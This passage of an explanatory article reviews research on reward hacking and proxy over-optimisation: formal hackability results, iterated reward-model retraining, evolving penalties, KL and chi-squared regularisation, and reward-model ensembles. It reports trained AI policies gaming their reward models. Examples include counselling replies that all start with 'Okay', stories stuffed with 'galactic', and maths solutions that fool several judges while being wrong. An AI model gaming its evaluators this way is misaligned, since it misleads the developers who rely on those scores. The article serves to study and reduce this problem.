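Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below 0. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, optimisation ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if both start at 2.

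The second case can still involve over-optimisation. If the optimiser uses up the spare resources before cutting beauty, it reaches a happiness of 4 and a beauty of 2, for a total of 6. The total then falls to 4.25 as it cuts beauty.

Extending the example to three features shows what a closer proxy achieves. Suppose the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 30 and each feature starts at 3, for a total of 9.

| Features in the proxy | Final state | Final true value |
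|---|---|---|
| x | 4.81, 0, 0 | 4.81 |
| x + y | 3.86, 3.86, 0 | 7.72 |
| x + y + z | 3.32, 3.32, 3.32 | 9.97 |

Adding the second feature to the proxy removes most of the loss, but the third feature still falls to 0 and the final state is worse than the starting one. In this model, a better-matched proxy reduces the harm, but only a proxy that includes every feature avoids it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the true value must eventually fall below any chosen level. Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee applies only if an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the two-feature example, beauty cannot fall below 0, so the damage stops there. The condition is too strong because it excludes any case with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail in those cases too.

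Neth's alternative compares the outcome with the starting state. Suppose a feature the proxy omits is currently above its lowest level, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the current one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. A department that rewards researchers only for the number of papers they publish would meet this condition if no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing the significant ones it publishes today. The result covers only the final outcome, not how soon the decline begins.

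Both versions assume that the optimiser can exchange one feature for another. In practice, many of the things people value rise together, and a weak optimiser may find no way to improve one while sacrificing the rest, but a stronger one might. The same proxy could therefore be safe for a weak system to optimise but not for a more capable one.

The image experiments only partly fit the model. Networks trained on GMSD, which ignores overall brightness, produced pictures that were too dark but not black, perhaps because the networks had first been trained on pixel error or because training stopped long before they reached the proxy's optimum.

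*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which catastrophic outcomes are possible for a wide class of environments and a wide class of tests meant to confirm that a system's values are right. It does not estimate how likely such outcomes are, which would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. The paper suggests assuming that simpler proxies are more likely.

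### Ranking every policy correctly

In all of these failures, the proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is impossible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

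A constant reward is unhackable but trivial, because it gives the optimiser nothing to improve. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward only if both rank all policies in the same order.

This is much harder to satisfy than it may seem, because ranking every single output correctly is not enough. Suppose three answers have these values:

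| Answer | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the answers correctly but can still rank policies wrongly. A policy that writes A 20% of the time and C otherwise averages 2 on the proxy and 0.4 in true value, while a policy that always writes B scores 1 on both. To rank all such policies correctly, the proxy must also get the relative sizes of the gaps between answers right.

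The theorem still holds if the comparison includes only policies whose proxy scores are close to the best possible, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. A developer can't avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that training will always find a policy that scores well on the proxy.

However, the definition is very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if the difference in true reward is tiny or no training run would move from one to the other. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore rules out a complete guarantee of safety for almost any imperfect proxy, but does not imply that optimising one will reduce true reward.

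### Restricting the policies

One reply is to consider fewer policies. For any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither scores all the policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Such a proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is better, but it never reverses their order.

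The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with each clean room worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because each extra proxy point adds a point of true value, which is enough to offset the most that neglecting the kitchen can lose. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those are worth 2 points together.

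Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, 10% of the time, earns an average of 0.1 on both measures. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true measure.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the comparison to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under its repaired proxy. It proves that the proxy is not hackable for this pair, so if the optimised policy has a higher proxy reward than the reference policy, it cannot have a lower true reward. However, the true reward could still have peaked partway through training and then fallen.

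### Correlation under the starting policy

Laidlaw and colleagues instead require a proxy to match the true reward only in ordinary behaviour. They define a proxy as a reward with a positive correlation r with the true reward, measured over the situations a starting policy reaches and the actions it takes there. They call the proxy hackable if a policy optimal for it has a lower true reward than the starting policy.

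The definition was tested in five environments. In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, and optimising the proxy without restriction made the true reward much worse. The reported rewards are medians over five runs.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward, starting policy | True reward after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Measures average speed, not commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
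| Pandemic response | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot | Uses a smaller reward model than the gold measure | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all plants appear watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain. With both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy,

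true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for average error, with 1 − r² in place of the error variance. For best-of-100 with normally distributed proxy scores, a correlation of 0.99 guarantees a true gain of at least 1.1 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees no gain at n = 100, but guarantees about 0.26 standard deviations at n = 10. The correlation a developer needs therefore depends on how much they plan to optimise.

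In tasks with many steps, χ² must compare how often the two policies reach each situation, not only how they act there. In the insulin simulator, one policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each decision, but over time these small differences pushed patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

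The theorem suggests a training penalty based on χ², but it does not guarantee that optimisation will improve the true reward. It also does not rule out over-optimisation, because this definition of reward hacking excludes a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the starting policy's.

### Matching the direction of improvement

Many systems improve by small steps along the proxy's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest. For such a system, the proxy's scores can be wrong as long as the angle between its gradient and the true value's gradient is less than 90 degrees. A small enough step then raises the true value. If the angle stays below 90 degrees along the whole path, the true value never falls.

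A proxy can match the true scores closely and still have very different gradients. Suppose the true value is x and the proxy is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The error never exceeds 0.01, but the proxy's slope varies between −9 and 11, while the true slope is always 1. The 2ε bound still applies to the output with the highest proxy score, but an optimiser that follows the proxy's gradient in small steps may never reach that output because it stops at the first local maximum.

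Two participants at a workshop compared the two kinds of match in an informal experiment. They used a small neural network with ten inputs as the true objective and trained a second network on 50 random points to serve as the proxy. They then moved a million random points uphill on the proxy for 50 steps and compared their true values with those of unoptimised points that had the same proxy scores.

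Optimised points were worse than unoptimised points with equal scores when the proxy was trained to match the true values, but better when it was trained to match the true gradients. The result was an average over ten repetitions.

Some of the benefit may come from having more data, since a gradient supplies ten numbers at each point and a value supplies only one. The experiment also compared points with equal proxy scores, so it did not test whether the true value peaked and then fell as optimisation continued.

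Gradients of the true objective are rarely available outside such toy problems. People can rate an answer, but they can't report how its quality would change with every possible edit. Having them compare an answer with slightly altered versions would give partial information about which changes improve it. Those comparisons would have to cover the outputs the system reaches during training, because a gradient that is correct at the start may point the wrong way later.

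## Does updating the proxy or limiting optimisation work better than one replacement?

Even a better-matched proxy may inaccurately score the new outputs that optimisation produces. Developers can update the proxy as the outputs change, or limit how far the system moves from outputs the proxy scores accurately. Updating can raise peak output quality as well as delay the later decline, whereas stopping optimisation early can only preserve the best quality a given proxy allows. Neither approach has reliably eliminated over-optimisation.

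### Retraining the reward model in rounds

In each round, developers optimise the policy for a while, collect human comparisons of its latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds

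(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)).

The total for k rounds is therefore

d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round gives. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.4. Covering the same distance in four rounds gives 3.2.

The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round, so a fourth reward model improves the policy as much as the first. It also assumes that distances add up from round to round. The formula rises without limit as k grows, so it must fail once the rounds become very short. Gao and colleagues expect a minimum distance below which it no longer holds, but they did not measure it.

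The benefit of retraining depends only on β, so retraining does not affect the error in α, which comes from selecting for noise. Retraining also can't correct a bias in the labels, since each new batch of comparisons will have the same bias.

### Four rounds against a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining of the reward model, using the 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues used for labels. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps.

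In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. When the policy restarted from its original version each round, the score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence. The gains diminished after about three rounds, which contradicts the assumption of constant coefficients. Every version of the method still over-optimised slightly.

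Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Some of that advantage comes from having more data, but reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also improved substantially over the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even when the total number did not grow.

The starting point of each round mattered more. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. Continuing from the previous round's policy, the procedure Gao and colleagues' formula describes, did worst. The continued policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. However, every round ran for a fixed number of steps, so the experiment does not show how well continuing would work if each round stopped at its peak.

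Restarting the policy makes the procedure a series of single replacements. Each new reward model learns from answers the policy wrote when trained on earlier reward models, and the policy then starts again without the flaws it had developed.

### Updating the proxy without new human labels

Human comparisons are expensive, so some methods reuse old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. Retraining at intervals gave better results than the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot supply information about kinds of answer missing from the data, such as the support chatbot's 300 useless steps.

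Another option is to turn the exploits into training data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They then paired responses containing known exploits with high-scoring, exploit-free responses to the same prompts. They added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

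The new reward model failed in the same way. The chatbot's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were new. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not indicate whether the new model would be harder to exploit.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with a method that updates the score during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a penalty for any it finds. A smaller model checks every response and deducts half a point for each penalty that applies. The reward model stays fixed, but the total score that the policy optimises changes as penalties are added.

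| Task and benchmark | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the final score with penalties was higher than the best score without them, so the method did better than stopping the ordinary run at its peak. Scores with penalties still fell slightly from their own peak, so some over-optimisation may have remained.

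Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These patterns are easy to spot in a sample of responses. The method cannot penalise a fault before it appears, and it may miss faults that the language model fails to flag. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a form of the same problem that is harder to detect. It also concludes that human preference data from outside the system is still needed.

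### Discriminators as proxies that change at every step

Adversarial image training updates the proxy far more often. The proxy is the discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator to tell real images from generated ones. If the generator finds an unnatural pattern that scores well, it soon appears among the discriminator's examples of generated images, and the pattern's score falls. This may be why such different perceptual metrics gave similar results in the super-resolution experiment when an adversarial loss was added.

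The discriminator needs no human labels, because the training program can automatically label the images it generated. But the discriminator learns only whether an image looks real, not whether the image is good or matches the user's request.

Constant updating can also make training unstable. Suppose every real image has a brightness of 0, every generated image has a brightness of x, and the discriminator's score for an image is its brightness multiplied by y. The generator raises its score by adding ηy to x, where η is the step size. At the same time, the discriminator lowers that score by subtracting ηx from y. Training should end with both x and y at 0, but each pair of updates multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With a step size of 0.1, the two networks are about 145 times further from the solution after 1,000 steps than at the start. A fixed proxy would not solve this problem either, because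 x would keep moving in one direction if the discriminator never changed.

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Its reward model scores the generator's partly finished internal representation of a video, which avoids having to generate the full video. With the reward model fixed and no other restraint on training, the videos began to blur after about 15 steps and collapsed by step 100.

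They then updated the reward model's scoring layers up to ten times for every generator update. Its training data included both good and poor real videos, so that it would learn to judge quality as well as realism. In one version, the generator had to reach a fixed target score of 0.9. The reward model scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training on the reward kept changing it. A benchmark measure of motion rose from 68 to 90 by step 300, then fell to 19 by step 750 as the videos became almost static.

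The final version stops optimising for a higher score once a generated video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt. It also pulls the generated video's internal features towards those of the real one. Su and colleagues report that it was still stable at step 600, with an average quality score of 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the original generator.

The evidence for that improvement is weak. The paper's appendix lists two runs of the final method at step 600, with average scores of only 81.0 and 81.4. It also says each version was trained for just 100 more generator steps from a shared checkpoint, which is too few to rule out a later collapse.

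### Early stopping

Early stopping leaves the proxy unchanged and ends training near the peak of the gold score. In the counselling experiment, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a score of 3.69 instead of 3.37. Developers cannot find that point from the proxy score, because the proxy score keeps rising after the peak. They need gold measurements during training, either from people or from a reliable substitute.

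Limiting optimisation does not require stopping exactly at the peak, but stopping too early loses less than stopping too late by the same factor. On Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, a policy that travels x times the distance to the peak gets x(1 − ln x) of the maximum gain. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85% of that gain, while stopping at twice the distance keeps 61%.

A held-out reward model can help a developer decide when to stop training without asking people to judge the chatbot again, though it misses errors it shares with the reward model used for training. Lambert's *Over Optimization* reports that, in the earlier experiment that split the human comparisons in half, gains stopped carrying over to the held-out model after about 150,000 training samples, so a developer could stop there.

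### KL penalties

A KL penalty reduces a policy's reward as it moves away from the starting policy. For each answer x, the training program uses

proxy score − λ ln(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, this subtracts λ times the KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as early stopping would. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

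The reinforcement-learning algorithm the researchers used also limits how much the policy can change in each update. This seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than an explicit KL penalty did, though they could not explain why.

A penalty strong enough to prevent a decline can also prevent useful changes. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that KL penalties can slow improvement in both the proxy and the true objective.

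### Chi-squared penalties

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that KL penalties are not enough to prevent over-optimisation and proposes a method based on the chi-squared divergence.

The earlier example of a one-in-a-billion answer that the proxy overrates by 100 points shows the difference. Suppose every other answer scores 0. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 5, the overrated answer's probability is multiplied by about 485 million before rescaling, so the policy gives that answer about a third of the time.

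If the penalty is instead λ/2 times χ², the multiplier grows in proportion to the score:

π(x)/π₀(x) = 1 + (score − average score)/λ,

as long as this is not negative. With the same λ of 5, the overrated answer becomes only 21 times as likely, which is still about two in 100 million. The policy would treat a rare answer that really deserved 100 points in the same way, so the protection has a cost.

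Jain and colleagues describe a way to use this penalty without retraining the language model. The method scores a sample of answers to set a threshold, then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability that rises linearly with its score above the threshold, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring answer. The original version, by Huang and colleagues, matches the theoretical minimum loss for an imperfect proxy up to a constant factor.

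Jain and colleagues tested noisy variants of two such methods, one based on KL and one on χ², with four reward models and two language models. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, ordinary best-of-n got worse beyond a certain n, but both restricted methods avoided this.

The right amount of restriction is hard to choose. For the KL version, and assuming normally distributed errors, Jain and colleagues prove that with enough samples the loss is at most of the order of

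λC + ε²/λ + ε√C,

where ε is the proxy's typical error. C equals 1 + χ² for the policy the developer hopes to match, so it is large when good answers are rare. The first term is the gain lost to too much restriction, and the second is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. With ε = 0.5 and C = 4, the best λ is 0.25, which makes the total 3. A λ four times as large or as small raises the total to 5.25. Developers rarely know C, so they can't calculate the best λ in advance.

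### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. Coste and colleagues defined three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two are pessimistic because they lower an output's score when the reward models disagree. The invented scores below show the difference. The first answer deserves 3 points and the other two deserve 2.

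| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploits one reward model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Exploits all five | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, while both pessimistic scores rank it below. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer. None of the three methods detects the error in the third answer's score, because the reward models all give it the same wrong score.

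Averaging can still help by cancelling errors that differ between reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the gold reward on the starting model's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to the gold reward, and uses this result to explain why ensembles help. But if each of k reward models has an error variance of v, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

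v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance by 40%, and using more cannot bring the reduction above 50%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that combining models in an ensemble does not remove the errors they share. It also reports that ensembles tend to work better when their members already differ before learning from human preferences. Training five copies of one language model on the same comparisons may therefore add little protection against over-optimisation.

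*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of a shared error. Several language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their combined judgement served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single judge. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

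Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, extends pessimistic scoring to disagreement among people. The method reduces the reward for an action when an ensemble of networks gives differing estimates of its long-term value or when annotators disagree about how good it is. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests on small grid-based tasks and simulated robots, with simulated annotators.

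The method assumes that the proxy's error is small wherever disagreement is low, and a shared error violates this assumption. The networks also learn from the same reward signal, so after enough experience of an exploit they may all assign it a high value. Only disagreement among the annotators could then expose the exploit.

### What each approach needs

Once developers have trained a better proxy, they can use it without collecting more human judgements. Repeated retraining needs fresh labels in every round, unless a discriminator or another model can supply them. Early stopping needs gold measurements to determine when to stop, though usually far fewer than a new reward model would need. Penalties and pessimistic scoring need no new labels during training, but they lose some of the possible gain. Along with overrated answers, they suppress excellent ones that are rare or that the reward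 models disagree about.

With a better proxy, updating it or limiting optimisation has smaller drawbacks but also smaller benefits. In Jain and colleagues' bound, halving the proxy's typical error halves both the best penalty strength and the resulting loss. In Gao and colleagues' estimate, halving β halves the benefit of retraining over a given distance.

The approaches also work together. Wolf and colleagues used a small KL penalty in every round of retraining. When they increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, using the mean or lowest score across models from different rounds worked nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons. Early stopping matters most when each round continues from the previous round's policy, because a policy that has already over-optimised is hard to repair even with a better reward model.
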